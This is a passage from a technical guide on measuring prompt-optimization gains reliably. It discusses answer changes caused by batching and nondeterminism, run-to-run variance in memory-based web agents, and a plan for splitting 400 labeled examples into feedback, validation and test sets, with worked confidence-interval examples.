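Running an unchanged prompt twice shows how many answers change by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with an unchanged Qwen3-8B model as a control for experiments on training model weights. On 200 mathematics problems at temperature 0, six answers changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong.

The main cause was batching, in which a server processes several requests together, slightly changing the calculations. In a separate test, 16 of the 200 answers changed between right and wrong when the server handled 64 requests at a time, compared with four when it handled one at a time.

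Hu and Tang saw the same effect with prompts. When they reran the starting prompt on GSM8K, up to 9.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong, and its accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. On TREC and Banking77, where the answers are short labels, at most 1.5% switched. A developer can measure this noise by running the starting prompt twice on the test set. The standard error of the gain already includes the noise, but averaging several runs per question reduces it.

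A single comparison of this kind can also mislead. Some studies count the problems a model never solved before a change but solved at least once afterward. Xu and colleagues applied this rule to an unchanged model with 128 attempts per problem, and it appeared to gain 7 of 25 unsolved problems. Requiring two successes removed all seven, but over 110 comparisons between runs of the unchanged model, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as gains. Estimates based on four baseline runs varied too much to be useful, while those based on nine were fairly stable. Anyone who reports that an optimized prompt solves "previously impossible" problems should also apply their counting rule to repeated runs of the original prompt.

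### Testing a prompt and testing an optimizer

One good test is enough to estimate how well a particular prompt works, but measuring how well an optimizer works takes several complete searches.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) measured how much results varied between runs for web-browsing agents that write lessons from earlier tasks into a memory. On 180 tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 points with a memory system called ReasoningBank. Across the whole WebArena benchmark, the memory raised the average success rate by 1.5 points, but three runs were too few to distinguish this gain from chance.

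Task order also mattered. The usual order starts with easier tasks, and when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, agents with ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than agents without a memory. These agents learn during the evaluation, unlike a prompt that stays fixed after optimization. But prompt optimizers also build each edit on earlier ones, so repeated searches should vary the order of the examples.

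Three searches give only a rough estimate of the gain. The research agent's held-out gain averaged 0.107 over its three runs, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.17 based on the differences between runs. A developer who runs several searches and wants to use one of the resulting prompts should choose it using the validation set.

### A plan for 400 labeled examples

A developer with 400 labeled examples could divide them like this:

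| Set | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 80 | The reflector reads these examples and their results |
| Validation | 120 | Scores decide between candidates, settings and repeated searches |
| Test | 200 | The starting prompt and the final prompt each run on these after every other decision |

The developer should remove duplicates before splitting the data, and then keep related examples, such as questions about the same document, in the same set. To find duplicates, the developer should compare the text, because the same question can appear under two IDs, as a few did in Hu and Tang's TREC data.

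The feedback set can be fairly small because optimizers like GEPA read only a few examples at a time. Dividing the remaining examples between validation and testing is harder. Suppose the search produces 20 candidates that vary as much as those in the earlier worked example. Moving 100 examples from the test set to the validation set would then improve the selected prompt by only about 0.4 points on average, but would raise the standard error of the test from 2.2 to 3.2 points.

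With 200 test questions and v equal to 0.1, a true gain of 6.3 points has an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The gain needed for the same chance falls to 3.4 points if the prompts disagree less often and v is 0.03, and rises to 8.9 points if v is 0.2.

Suppose the new prompt fixes 22 test answers and breaks 8. The gain is 7.0 points, with a standard error of 2.7 and a 95% interval from 1.7 to 12.3, so the prompt is very likely better. The developer should report this interval, both prompts' test scores, the validation gain, the size of each set, the number of candidates and searches, and how many times anyone used the test set.

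If the prompt instead fixes 14 answers and breaks 8, the gain is 3.0 points and the interval runs from −1.6 to 7.6. Because the interval includes zero, 200 questions are too few to tell whether the prompt is better. The developer can label more examples or choose between the prompts on other grounds, such as length. If the developer revises the prompt because of this result, the 200 questions become validation examples and the next version needs a new test set.
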